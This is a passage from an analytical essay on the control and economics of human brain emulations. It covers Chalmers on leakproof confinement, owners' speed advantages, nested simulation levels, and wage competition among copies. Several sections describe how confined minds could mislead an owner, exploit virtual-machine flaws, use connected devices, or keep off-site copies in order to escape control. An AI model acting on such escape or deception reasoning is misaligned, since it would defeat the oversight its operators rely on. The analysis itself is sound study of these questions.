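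He might ask the emulations for summaries, but then somebody has to write them. After Cliff's linguists fail, he recruits one of the creatures, called Primo, as a secret informant. Primo has trouble following the experts he spies on, and after the escape Cliff decides that Primo betrayed him. From outside, an informant who is lying looks much like one who didn't understand. The owner of emulations would at least share a language with them to begin with, although he might not keep it. Most English speakers today can't read the English of a thousand years ago, and a thousand years is one calendar year in the data centre. He could slow the change by restarting workers from older saved states. (Whether copies of one trusted person could do the reading for him is a question for *Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying*.)

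The philosopher David Chalmers considered making artificial minds safe by keeping them inside a simulated world from which no information leaks. He concluded that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because even looking at a mind lets information out, and a mind that has no effect on us is of no use to us. If it can also talk to us, it can tell us about the good it would do with more access, such as curing diseases. He therefore thought that we would also have to stop information leaking in, by not talking to the minds or telling them about ourselves. A mind that knew human psychology could work out what would make us let it out, even if it could only act while we watched.

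Chalmers's most confident claim is that minds far more intelligent than any human would almost certainly escape confinement if they wanted to. He was more hopeful about confining less advanced minds, and recommended starting them in virtual worlds. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than the person it came from has much longer to think but is no more intelligent, so his most confident claim doesn't directly apply to it. His advice to keep information about the human world out of the virtual one can't work for emulations, because each arrives with a lifetime of memories of the human world, and some may have met the owner.

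In a sceptical reply to Chalmers on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci said he had thought the easiest answer was to unplug the machines. Pigliucci is right that a virtual world needs a real computer, and an owner who is frightened enough can always shut that computer down. Doing so makes him completely safe but ends the emulations' output. He also has to want to do it, and he won't if the emulations have misled him into being pleased with them.

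An owner who neither shuts the emulations down nor trusts everything they tell him can give them work whose results are easier to check than to produce. He may be able to verify a mathematical proof with ordinary software, or test an engine by running it, without trusting whoever made it. The test shows only that the engine does what he tested it for. He is least able to check the advice he needs to stay in power, such as whom to promote or whether some emulations are plotting against him. A cautious owner could run a modest business selling proofs and engines, but to get the full value of a million fast minds, he has to let them make decisions that he can't review.

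### An owner who is faster than his workers

All of this assumes that the owner is slow, but on Hanson's account he doesn't have to be. If cost is proportional to speed, whoever has the most hardware can afford to be the fastest. Suppose the owner has himself scanned and runs as an emulation at a million times human speed. He costs as much as a thousand of his workers, or 0.1% of the data centre. A day for them is almost three years for him, so they can't finish a plan before he notices it.

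Hanson bases the estimate on the fact that the brain does many slow things at once, so adding processors makes it run faster. Above a million times human speed, he expects the price to rise steeply, up to a limit of perhaps a billion times. Critics have replied that real processors become less efficient the faster they run, and that not every task can be divided efficiently among more of them. They may be right about today's chips, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the owner to be unable to afford the top speed. If that speed cost ten times what Hanson expects, it would still use only 1% of the data centre.

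Hanson forecasts that emulations would run at standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below. He expects bosses to be fast, partly because a faster mind can out-think the other side in a negotiation and one very fast manager can do work that many managers would otherwise have to coordinate. In one example, a firm has 256 workers in teams of four under 64 line managers, with 21 more managers above them in three layers. He replaces the 21 with one boss who runs 21 times faster than everybody else. In his most hierarchical version, the line managers speed up temporarily to meet the boss, who can inspect their emotions while hiding his own. Since faster emulations would also tend to be richer, such a boss might own much of the firm. Hanson concludes that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among humans.

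In an online discussion of Hanson's example, one critic asked why the workers should stay slow. Sixteen workers, four line managers and a boss, all running 16 times faster, would do as much work as the original 256 and take up far less memory. If firms did this, the boss would think no faster than his staff. Hanson answered that fast emulations have to be close together to talk without noticeable delays, so they need expensive space in a city centre, and that there is usually little reward for finishing a task much earlier than necessary. The critic objected that emulations could run fast most of the time and slow down for the occasional distant conversation.

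The critic has a good point about efficiency, but a lead in speed is cheap enough that an owner who wants to stay in power could pay for one even if it did nothing for productivity. He also sets everybody else's speed. Readers of Hanson's blog suggested that emulations might come to see processing power as a right that nobody may buy or sell, or might tax fast emulations to speed up slower ones. An owner who answers to nobody can ignore both ideas.

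A slower emulation can still have more power than a faster one. Hanson's post *What Status Ems?* lists many things besides speed that might give an emulation high status, including the wealth of its lineage, the number of its copies and their potential political influence. A fast boss with one copy may have to deal with a slower lineage of a hundred thousand copies who vote together.

Running fast also wears the owner out. At a million times human speed, he would reach Hanson's retirement age of a few centuries of experience within hours. He would have to run slowly most of the time and accelerate only when something happened, so somebody, or some automatic rule, would have to speed him up in time. He could avoid wearing out by restarting from a saved state, but he would forget whatever he had learned about his workers since the save.

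An owner who becomes an emulation also gives up the one clear advantage of being human, which is that nobody can pause him. Anyone with the right password or access to the power switch could pause him or turn him off, just as he can with the other emulations in his data centre. If a human technician took a minute to cross the room and turn him off, the owner would experience that minute as almost two years. He could use the time to write the technician a carefully argued message, but the technician might not stop to read it.

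## Whether owning the lowest simulation level gives lasting power

Whoever controls the computer's power supply can switch off an owner who becomes an emulation. If that person's world were also a simulation, someone else could switch her off too. So the base level seems to be the safest place for anyone who wants lasting power, because the computers there are physical objects and nobody at a lower level can switch them off.

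### Ada, Ben and Cleo

Suppose Ada is a human who owns a data centre. Ben is an emulation running on her machines, and he rents extra capacity there to run a simulated world. Cleo, another emulation, lives and works in that world. Ada is at the base level, Ben is one level up and Cleo is two levels up.

Ordinary computers already support this kind of nesting. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a complete computer, so it can run other programs, including more virtual machines. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) cites the observation that virtual machines are already nested a few levels deep.

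| Who acts | On Ada | On Ben | On Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | – | Can stop, slow, copy or restore him | Can stop her by stopping Ben's rented machines, but has to understand Ben's software to find her individually |
| Ben | Can withhold rent or work, and use any connection she allows him | – | Can stop, slow, copy or restore her, and choose what she perceives |
| Cleo | Can normally reach her only through Ben | Can argue with him, refuse to work or work badly | – |

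Ben keeps his power over Cleo only as long as Ada lets him. If she halves the capacity he rents, Cleo's world has to run at half speed or hold half as many people. If she restores Ben and his world to yesterday's state, he may have to face the rebellion he put down this morning again.

Ben is one simulation level above Ada because his mind runs on her machines. A human tenant who ran the same simulated world from a flat across town would be on Ada's level, and she couldn't pause him.

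Each deeper level of simulation has less computing power. *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020) models a base civilisation that divides its computing power equally among λ simulated worlds, each of which may do the same. If the base civilisation is generation 1, a world in generation *g* gets less than 1/λ^(*g*−1) of the power that the base civilisation spends on simulation. Suppose Ada's data centre has room for a million emulations at 1,000 times human speed. If it were divided equally among 1,000 worlds, each would have room for 1,000 people. If each of those worlds then divided its whole share among 1,000 worlds of its own, each of these would have room for only one person, or for more people running more slowly.

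*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) considers the same limit from the simulators' side. As the inhabitants start their own simulations, the whole stack slows down unless the simulators add computing power. Ada therefore has a financial reason to stop Ben's residents from running simulations, or to shut down a tenant who allows it.

### Bostrom's remark and the argument built on it

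In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom compared simulators to gods because they made the world their subjects see, can break its physical laws and can monitor everything in it. He added that all simulators except those at the fundamental level of reality are subject to "sanctions by the more powerful gods living at lower levels".

It is easy to read the exception as a promise of safety for whoever is at the bottom, but Bostrom's claim is narrower. Ben has to fear Ada, and Ada has nobody beneath her to fear. Bostrom didn't say what she has to fear from other people on her own level, or how long anyone's power lasts. To get lasting power out of his remark, someone would have to argue roughly like this:

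1. Whoever controls a level can alter everything that runs on it.
2. The people above can affect that level only through channels its controller permits.
3. So they can't remove its controller.
4. So the controller's power lasts.

Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes a ruler who wants to stay in power forever and gets hold of the virtual environment's source code, or uses robots to alter the server. He then changes the environment so that nobody else can ever take over. If a change of ruler is about to happen, the environment blocks it or resets itself to an earlier state.

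Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists reasons why earlier dictators couldn't hold power permanently. They died, new generations replaced the people they ruled, they couldn't monitor everybody, and bad weather and shortages upset their plans. He thinks digital technology could remove all of these obstacles. No past ruler could restore his country to an earlier state, so the fall of past tyrannies is weaker evidence about Ada than about another human king.

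### Altering a mind without knowing what to alter

Ben and Cleo are stored as numbers in the memory of Ada's computers, and she can change any of those numbers, so she can alter them both. But to edit their beliefs or loyalties, she needs knowledge of the brain that owning the hardware doesn't give her. To edit Cleo's, she also has to work out how Ben's software stores a mind.

Direct access to the hardware might let Ada read the surface of Cleo's thoughts. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a reply to Karnofsky, Hanson doubts that this would add much for a ruler who can already hear everything people say and control their news. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some of the people supposed to catch them might be lazy, corrupt or rebels themselves.

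A reset avoids these problems, because Ada can restore an old copy of a mind without understanding it. Hanson objects that this would be "crazy expensive" in a competitive economy. Equipment, firms and working habits keep changing, and workers restored from an old copy would know only how to do the jobs of their time. If the economy doubled every month, as he has estimated, workers saved a year ago would have learned their jobs in an economy about four thousand times smaller.

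Karnofsky replied in the comments that an owner could reset everyone's mind and still keep particular information, such as research results, so a reset would lose less. He has a point, especially if the workers are fast. If they need a year of their own time to catch up and run at 1,000 times human speed, they would take less than nine hours by Ada's clock, a delay she could accept in an emergency. But if she reset them every day, they would spend more than a third of their time retraining. She could therefore use resets to stop an occasional rebellion, but her business wouldn't be competitive if she used them whenever the workers did something she disliked.

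### Channels out of the simulation

A simulated world earns no income unless it provides something to the world outside. Hanson complains that Karnofsky seems to imagine emulations living in a kind of afterlife, where nothing they do helps keep the computers running. Hanson forecasts that emulations will do almost all work, including building and maintaining the computers, supplying their energy and cooling, and writing their code. An owner could instead pay to run a world where everybody plays out some fantasy, just as a billionaire today could pay people to do this on his island. Hanson knows of no billionaire who wants this enough to try even a tiny version.

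So Ada has to permit some channels, and she can't choose everything that comes through them. Suppose Cleo's firm writes control software for cooling pumps, Ben sells it, and a contractor installs it in Ada's building. Cleo now has some influence over the temperature of Ada's computer room, although she lives two levels above Ada and hasn't broken into anything.

An emulation who steers a repair robot has even more influence. Her office is virtual, but the robot's arm is in Ada's server room and can pull out a cable. A mind's level depends on where it runs, but it can act on lower levels if it is connected to something there.

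Some channels are open by mistake. In 2015 the security researcher Jason Geffner reported a flaw in the simulated floppy-disk drive of several common virtual machines. A program inside the virtual machine could use the flaw to break out and run on the physical computer underneath. The virtual machines included the drive even though hardly anyone still used floppy disks. Fast emulations would have far longer than Ada to look for flaws like this.

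Being able to affect the base level isn't enough to take it over. If Cleo overheats the computers, she stops herself as well. To replace Ada, the emulations would also need allies outside the simulation. Ada can make this harder by buying only products that are easy to check and having humans do the repairs. A careful owner might well make it impossible for the emulations to remove her by themselves, but she would then depend on her human repair staff, who are on her own level.

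### Neighbours at the base level

Even if Ada has closed every unwanted channel and nobody above can touch her, she could still lose the data centre next month. A bank could repossess it, the electricity company could cut her off, or police could arrive with a warrant. A rival could buy her out or send armed men. She can't rewind any of these people as she can Ben, because none of them runs on her computers.

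The worst problem with the base-level argument is that its conclusion, that nobody can remove Ada, doesn't follow. The argument shows at most that nobody above her can, but the people who usually remove owners live on the same level as the owner.

The company HavenCo discovered this with ordinary servers. Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* describes how American entrepreneurs started it in 2000 on an old anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the British coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo planned to keep its customers' data there, beyond the reach of any other country.

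HavenCo ran its servers on a platform controlled by Sealand's rulers. *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* quotes one of the founders saying the company was "probably effectively 'nationalized'" by Sealand. The founders had earlier left the Caribbean island of Anguilla partly because they worried about corruption there, so they knew that a host government could be a danger to them. This is one founder's account of one small company, and nobody lived on its servers, but it is an example of a company that put its computers out of other countries' reach and then lost control to the people who controlled the site.

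Karnofsky accepts much of this. He writes that even a government with complete control over its own society could be attacked from outside, and that technology seems less likely to remove this source of change than the others. He suggests three ways in which it might disappear anyway:

- Whoever first automates scientific research, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take over.
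- The major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree to leave one another alone.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Hanson also worries about a world government with no rivals, and about isolated places where defence is far easier than attack. He thinks emulations make a world government more likely, because most of them would live in one or a few big cities. So he and Karnofsky both think that a tyranny over emulations could last if nobody outside could challenge it. But Hanson expects outside competition to be the usual case, while Karnofsky thinks it might end for good.

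Ada's place at the bottom of the stack doesn't give her any of Karnofsky's three advantages. To get one, she would have to win a war, sign a treaty or move a long way away. If a ruler did get rid of every outside rival, his subjects would be in trouble even if he were an emulation himself, like the ruler in Karnofsky's example.

Ada will also die. Karnofsky notes that digital people need not age, but Ada could avoid aging this way only by becoming an emulation. She would then no longer be at the base level and would depend on whoever looks after her machine or programs its robots. If she stays human, her heirs will get the building, and they may not want to run it as she did.

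### A copy on another machine

Ada controls only one building at the base level, and other people own computers there too, so the argument also wrongly treats a level as having a single controller.

Suppose Cleo, before moving into Ben's world, left a saved state with Dan, who owns a data centre in another country. Ada later gets annoyed with Cleo and deletes her. Dan starts the copy, who remembers everything up to the day she was saved. Ada can't stop this copy, slow her down or restore her to an earlier state. As Hanson notes, direct access to the hardware lets someone end "local copies". To reach the copy in Dan's building, Ada has to pay him, sue him or break in.

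Ada can no longer be sure of silencing Cleo by deleting her either, because the copy can tell Ada's customers what she remembers.

But a copy goes out of date quickly. If Cleo lived at 1,000 times human speed and Ada deleted her a week after the copy was saved, that week was 19 years for Cleo. The copy has never met the friends Cleo made in that time and doesn't know about the quarrel with Ada.

Keeping the copy up to date requires a connection that Ada can cut. Suppose a saved mind takes up a million gigabytes and the line out of the building carries ten gigabits a second. Sending the whole file would take about nine days, which Cleo would experience as 25 years. Sending only what has changed would be faster, but Ada could still notice it or block it. Cleo therefore has to arrange her exit before she and Ada fall out, because afterward she may not be able to send anything.

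Copying Cleo also leaves the original where she was. If Dan starts the copy while the original is still in Ben's world, the copy is free of Ada but the original isn't. Ada can then threaten the original to influence the copy. How well that works depends on how much the two care about each other, and people who share most of a lifetime's memories might care a great deal.

Then there is Dan, who has all the powers over the copy that Ada had over Cleo. Karnofsky warns against a rule under which anyone who owns a server can run whatever they like on it, including copies of anyone. A commenter on the forum post *A world of competing human emulations...*, whose author would like to live in such a world, similarly fears private servers full of emulations whose owners do anything they want to them. With one more copy in the world, Cleo is harder to destroy and easier to abuse. The copy is a good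 means of exit only if Dan is better than Ada, or if the copy could leave him too. (Whether owners would compete to treat emulations well is a question for *Competition among copies and among owners*.)

If Ada controlled every computer in the world, no one would be in Dan's position. She would be a singleton, or close to one, and would still control any copy on another machine.

### If no owner can be sure of being at the base level

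Ada believes that she is at the base level, but she could be wrong. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested that if nobody could be sure of being at the base level, everybody would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even people who really were at the base level would then have a reason to behave well. That would give people in the simulations above them more reason to behave well too, because they would have better grounds for expecting their simulators to be moral.

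Ada has more reason than most people to take this seriously, because she runs simulated people for a living and so knows they are possible. If she is simulated, though, she is probably near the base level, because *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* implies that worlds far above it lack the computing power to run conscious minds of their own.

Suppose Ada could gain *G* by treating her emulations cruelly. She thinks there is a probability *p* that she is simulated. If she is, there is a chance *k* that her simulator will punish her for cruelty and a chance *r* that he will punish her for being kind, for example because kindness is dull to watch. If either punishment would cost her *L*, restraint is in her interest only when

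*p* × (*k* − *r*) × *L* > *G*

With *p* at 10%, *k* at 2% and *r* at 1%, the punishment would have to be more than a thousand times as large as the gain. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows how to find the right ones. An eternal afterlife would make *L* enormous, but that would deter cruelty only if *k* is larger than *r*, and if *k* is smaller, cruelty is the better choice under the same formula.

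Nobody knows what simulators want. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, guessed at their motives from why people make simulations now, and expected most historical simulations to be for entertainment. One of his examples is a party simulated so that one visitor from the future can attend. A simulated guest at that party has no reason to save for retirement, but one who wants to go on living should keep the visitor amused and stop people from leaving.

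Hanson advises people who might be simulated to care less about others, live more for today, be entertaining and keep famous people happy. He also recommends living a praiseworthy life in case the simulators like to play a moral god, which is one possibility among several. Ada could find some excuses for cruelty in this list. She would have more trouble using Hanson's suggestion that some of the people around her may be mindless extras, because a program that only mumbles in the background couldn't do her emulations' work.

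*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft by Bostrom (2024), develops the idea. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that prevail at the largest scale, which might include simulators, advanced civilisations or a god. He argues that people have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms, if it has any. But he allows that a simulator may be unable to intervene, for instance because intervening would make the simulation useless. He also notes that some of the prudential reasons depend on people's uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. If Ada found convincing evidence that she was at the base level, for example, she would no longer fear simulators.

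The moral reasons might still hold, since not all of them depend on punishment. Bostrom compares them to a visitor's reasons for following the rules of someone's house. But Ada has never met the host and doesn't know the rules. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on LessWrong, asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable and concludes that the idea's assumptions about what such beings want need better support.

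The fear of punishment that sustains Bostrom's circle of good behaviour could also weaken it. Suppose Ada's simulator fears his own simulator and so tries hard not to harm anyone he simulates. He might rescue Ada's emulations, but he might equally hesitate to punish Ada, because he simulates her too.

Ben's position is clearer because he knows that he is above the base level and who is beneath him. Ada could ban him in his lease from mistreating his residents, and cut off his capacity if he does. She could ask Cleo whether he complies, provided he can't tamper with what Cleo tells her. Nobody beneath Ada is known to be able to do the same to her, so if anyone makes her treat emulations decently, it will have to be her neighbours, her customers or a court.

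If the bank repossesses the data centre, Ben and Cleo will have a new owner who can do to them everything that Ada could. Their place in the stack means somebody will have those powers over them. What happens among the people and institutions at the base level determines who that is, what rules bind that person, and whether another owner would take Ben and Cleo in.

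## Competition among copies and among owners

A bank that repossesses Ada's data centre will want income from it, so it will rent the machines to whoever pays most. Ben and Cleo may lose their places to another emulation that can pay slightly more, and the bank may then lose its tenants to a data centre that charges slightly less. Competition among workers lowers their pay, and competition among owners lowers rents, which can ruin an owner whose costs are too high. An owner who makes copies of himself may also have to compete with them for the data centre.

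### Copying until the wage equals the rent

In 1994 Hanson used the example of a contract lawyer to explain how copying would lower wages. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. The lawyer has no preference about having a copy around, so she agrees if she thinks it could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, she may agree even if the copy would start out owing the price of its brain and body.

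The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing to more copies until the expected wage falls to her minimum. Most lawyers might refuse to think like this, but a few who did would be enough to bring the wage down to about the lowest that any one of them accepts. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the person who accepts that wage.

Suppose a machine that runs one emulation rents for $1 an hour, and 1,000 emulated lawyers each do work worth $10 an hour. Suppose also that customers spend the same total on contracts whatever the price. Doubling the number of lawyers would then halve what each one earns.

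| Copies | Each one's hourly pay | Total pay | Total rent | Left for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9 |
| 2,000 | $5 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $4 |
| 5,000 | $2 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $1 |
| 10,000 | $1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Another copy is worth making as long as it can earn more than its rent, so copying stops at 10,000. If there were only 1,000 machines, the lawyers would be no better off, because would-be copies would bid the rent up to $10.

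Under Hanson's argument about the lawyer, wages would stop falling a little above the rent. If every suitable person insists on 50 cents an hour beyond the rent, copying stops at a wage of $1.50. But anyone who will accept 40 cents can then fill the market with copies of herself, and Hanson expects the descendants of the few people willing to work for least to dominate after a while. He puts wages near the full cost of the hardware in a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economics website Econlib quoted in a 2016 review. He assumes there that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other.

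They would have good reason to organise. If the lawyers agreed to stop at 2,000, each would keep $4 an hour. But any of them could then lend a new copy its rent and take most of the copy's $4 as interest, so each has a reason to cheat. Hanson suggested that a lineage might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no copy could make more on its own. He was doubtful about strong cartels, though. In a remark quoted in *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman, Hanson asks whether the reader has ever watched twins fight. Even a perfectly disciplined lineage can't keep its price up if another lineage can do the work. (Lineages whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group might do better. See *Whether an owner could produce loyal enforcers by copying*.)

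Now somebody scans a lawyer who is 5% more productive. She does $1.05 worth of work in an hour, while the others do $1 worth, so she can outbid them for an hour on a machine by up to five cents. Machine owners replace the old lawyers with her copies until none of the old lawyers is left. Shulman concludes that small differences in productivity between templates would lead to large differences in market share.

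Training has the same effect. Workers on subsistence wages can't spare thousands of hours to study, so an investor pays for one of them to learn a new programming language and then copies the graduate. Her copies displace all the programmers who never had the chance to learn it. Shulman expects this to happen again and again, since even a modest change in the market could make a new round of training worthwhile. (Whether the losers would accept eviction is a question for *Eviction, revolt and whether property would be respected*.)

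### Who gets the surplus

The more productive lawyer doesn't necessarily get rich either. If independent copies of her compete for a limited number of machines, they bid the rent up to $1.05 and the hardware owner gets all the extra income. If an investor owns her scan and decides who may use it, he can offer slightly more than $1 per machine and keep almost five cents on each. If there are plenty of machines at $1, her copies undercut one another until contracts are about 5% cheaper, and the customers benefit.

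She could ask for a share before she agrees to the scan. But if the next-best candidate is 4% more productive than the old lawyers, investors lose only a cent an hour per copy by scanning him instead, so she can't get more than that. As Shulman points out, investors can choose whom to scan and whom to train, and hardware owners can rent to anyone. Still, a cent an hour from each of ten million copies is $100,000 an hour, so a few people might become very rich by selling their scans, although the copies would earn only enough to keep running.

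Hanson's argument that the first few dozen people scanned might fill nearly all the jobs seems to conflict with this picture of constant displacement. He thought early emulations might have more experience and lower costs, and that employers would see them as a proven product. (He added that many of them might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment with their brains.)

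Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of introducing a newcomer and the size of the occupation. If scanning and training her costs $500 million and her work is worth five cents an hour more than the incumbent's, her backers must sell ten billion hours of it to break even. Ten thousand lawyers working around the clock at human speed would take 114 years to do that much work. A million emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would take ten hours. Early lineages are therefore fairly safe in small occupations, but in large ones even an expensive newcomer can displace them.

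Hanson also expects wages to stop rewarding most differences in talent, because firms could copy the most skilled person as easily as anyone else, so her skill would no longer be scarce. Wages would still vary to cover the cost of training for particular tasks. Lawyers would no longer cost so much more than janitors, so firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Wealth could stay unequal even if wages became more equal, as he predicts. In the example, all 10,000 lawyers earn $1 an hour, while a single owner of their machines would take in $10,000 an hour.

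Ordinary people could also end up better off. Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth would grow, so anyone with shares in the firms that lend to emulations could gain more from those shares than she lost in wages. He suggested that people prepare by selling fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. A human or emulation who owned nothing except the ability to work would lose badly.

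### Rival owners

Suppose a machine costs its owner 60 cents an hour. Fifty cents covers power, cooling, repairs and eventual replacement, and the other ten is an ordinary return on his investment. If he charges $1, a second owner with the same costs can take his tenants by charging 95 cents. The first owner then has to drop to 90, and they keep undercutting each other until the rent is close to 60.

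The tenants gain very little from this price war. As machines get cheaper, more copies become worth running, until there are nearly 17,000 lawyers, each doing work worth 60 cents an hour. They still have nothing left after paying rent, and the customers get cheaper contracts.

An owner without rivals would rather run fewer machines. Customers in the example spend $10,000 an hour on contracts whatever the price. If he runs 10,000 machines at $1 an hour each, his costs are $6,000 and he makes $4,000 above an ordinary return. If he runs 1,000 machines at $10, he makes $9,400 above it. Real customers would buy fewer contracts or find substitutes as the price rose, so he couldn't keep raising it indefinitely. But he would usually still hold back some capacity, so a monopoly would probably have fewer emulations and a richer owner than a competitive market.

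Owners have little reason to compete by treating emulations well. Employers today compete for workers because workers are scarce, but an owner with a willing template can add a worker for the price of another machine. Suppose Cleo wants to move to Dan's data centre because he guarantees every tenant some free time, which costs him three cents an hour. To cover that, he would have to charge her 63 cents an hour, but she earns a subsistence wage of 60 cents. Dan can keep the policy only if rested emulations do at least three cents' worth of extra work an hour or he accepts earning less. An emulation with rare training could bargain for better terms, at least until Dan got a copy of someone with the same training.

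Competition would leave room for comforts that cost almost nothing, such as a beautiful virtual office, but not for long holidays that fail to make emulations more productive. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, Hanson says that earning a low wage is not like being a slave. Emulations might work long hours, but they needn't feel pain, hunger or cold, and their surroundings could look luxurious. Another participant replied that if luxury distracted them from work, emulations who didn't care about it would take their place. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting.

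Competition between owners also makes it harder for an owner to protect himself from his emulations. If he pauses them every night while he sleeps and his costs continue while the machines are idle, each useful hour costs him 90 cents instead of 60, and a careless rival who runs his emulations all night can undercut him. Slowing them down, checking their work or resetting them after a plot also raises the cost of each useful hour. A monopolist with $9,400 to spare can afford these precautions, but an owner in a price war has to run his emulations fast and accept the risk that they misbehave.

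### When outsiders can build

Rents of $10 an hour will attract anybody who can provide a machine for 60 cents an hour. The owner's monopoly lasts only if something keeps these competitors out. He might control the only factory that makes suitable chips, or a friendly government might refuse everyone else a permit. Land and electricity could be obstacles too. If competitors can get all of these, he can charge monopoly rents only until they finish building.

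Builders also need a workforce, and if the monopolist has all the emulations, he can refuse to hire any out to a rival. But the rival needs only one willing template for each skill, and could buy or steal it.

Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models when owners of computing power earn lasting rents. In one version, the stock of computers is fixed, technical progress makes each one more useful, and customers want only a fixed amount of output. The rent falls from about 64 units to almost nothing. In the other, the computers limit output and customers keep wanting more than the limit, so the rent rises from about 446 units to 607. These figures come from simulations with invented inputs. Song used AI tools extensively for the mathematics and the drafting, and says the proofs still need a final check by hand. But the underlying point is ordinary economics: a fixed number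 of machines isn't enough to make an owner rich if people don't want more than the machines can deliver.

Demand for hardware would probably stay high for a long time in an economy of emulations, because copies will rent any machine that costs less than they can earn on it. The main threat to the owner's monopoly is then new supply. Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month, which would require building machines very quickly. The owner can keep his monopoly during this growth if he does all the building, but he may lose it within a few weeks if outsiders can build equally fast.

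### Thrift

Rivals can also overtake an owner without taking a single tenant from him. Two owners start with equal wealth, and both earn 10% in each period. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends some of his income and grows at 8%. After *t* periods, the second owner's share of their combined wealth is

share = 1 / (1 + (1.10/1.08)^*t*)

After 50 periods the second owner holds about 29% of their combined wealth, after 100 about 14%, and after 250 about 1%. His own wealth still grows, and after 50 periods it is 47 times what he started with. But the first owner's wealth is by then 117 times its starting value, so the first owner can outbid him for any scarce site or template. If the economy doubles every month, 10% growth takes about four days, and those 50 periods last about seven months.

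Today such gaps tend to matter less, because machines need people to operate them. Trammell and Patel (2025) explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated more capital in the past, the return on it fell and wages rose. If machines could do all the work, this correction would stop, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the change and their heirs, especially those who saved most and invested for the long run.

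Trammell and Patel write about robots and AI, but their main assumption also fits workers who can be copied. Someone who buys another machine can immediately put another worker on it, so he never runs short of workers to use his equipment.

Their conclusion depends on other conditions that may not hold. A war, a heavy tax on capital or an extravagant heir can break up a fortune. In a reply titled *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complains that it is easy to lose track of everything in the argument, including how fast equipment wears out and how investment returns differ. In a data centre, such details could easily matter more than thrift. If the spendthrift owner bought machines that lasted longer, his fortune might grow faster than his thriftier rival's.

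New companies are another way for fortunes to change hands, since much of their value goes to founders and early employees rather than to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once the entrepreneurs are themselves pieces of capital that somebody owns. An emulated founder who belongs to her backer, or who owes him everything she will ever earn, is in much the same position. If she may keep shares in her company, she could become an owner herself. (What emulations could legally own is a question for *Law, votes and the prospects of a more equal order*.)

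### Which copy owns the data centre

Ada might become an emulation so that she can keep running the data centre after her body dies. Suppose the scan destroys her brain and her staff start two emulations from it. Both remember buying the building, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Hanson's contract lawyer could keep everything because she was still there after the copying and the copy had been made for a job, but that rule doesn't settle who would own Ada's property.

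Ada could settle the matter before the scan by writing a will. She doesn't yet know which of the two she will be, so she has no reason to favour either. If she leaves everything to one, the other will still know every password she had up to the day of the scan, and could use them to steal from the heir. The heir can change the passwords, but the disinherited Ada will be good at guessing the new ones.

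If the hardware's owner splits her estate equally with a copy of herself, and every owner does the same in each later round, ten rounds of copying leave 1,024 owners with less than a tenth of a percent each. They can easily divide the income, but they still have to decide who controls the main power switch, which can't be divided.

The copies could instead own everything jointly. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating all the copies of a person as a single "citizen unit", which would have a fixed number of votes, pay for its own copies and govern itself however it liked. This would stop Ada from gaining votes by copying herself, and it would keep the estate together. Others asked what happens when copies become different people. They might need a right to leave, and the proposer suggested limiting how many could leave each year, or letting every unit split in two once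 every set number of years. Each Ada who left would either take part of the estate or leave with nothing.

A more basic difficulty raised in the discussion is that such rules need somebody strong enough to enforce them, and there may be nobody to do so between two Adas in their own data centre. Whatever the will says, control could go to the copy who changes the passwords first. Ada could require both copies to approve every important command, but then either could block a decision, including one needed to stop a revolt.

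The two have little to quarrel about on the first day. But at a speed ratio of 1,000, they have lived apart for 19 subjective years by the end of the first week. If one of them has learned to enjoy spending money, her share of the family fortune will shrink like the spendthrift owner's. Even if some version of Ada is still in charge after a year, the woman who wrote the will might have disliked her.

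She could avoid this by never running more than one copy of herself. She would then have no rivals who know her passwords, but if something went wrong with her, nobody could take over except a saved state that someone else would have to start.

### Selection against whatever does not pay

Repeated competition would also change the character of emulations and their owners. Hanson expects lineages that are too reluctant to copy themselves to lose out. Lineages that copy themselves simply because they like having copies would become numerous at first, then fall behind because they waste money. The lineages whose habits bring the highest long-run return would win. He expects these winners to give up "frills" that are not good investments but keep leisure that makes them more productive, so they would not become as poor as possible.

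Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how far this might go. People may enjoy humour, love, art and play because these things once helped their ancestors survive or attract a mate. If they no longer help anyone compete, lineages that do without them will have more resources for making copies. Bostrom also imagines minds that outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until a rich and complex economy contains no one who is conscious. He presents these as possibilities rather than forecasts. They go beyond Hanson's scenario, in which people can make only small changes to an emulated brain.

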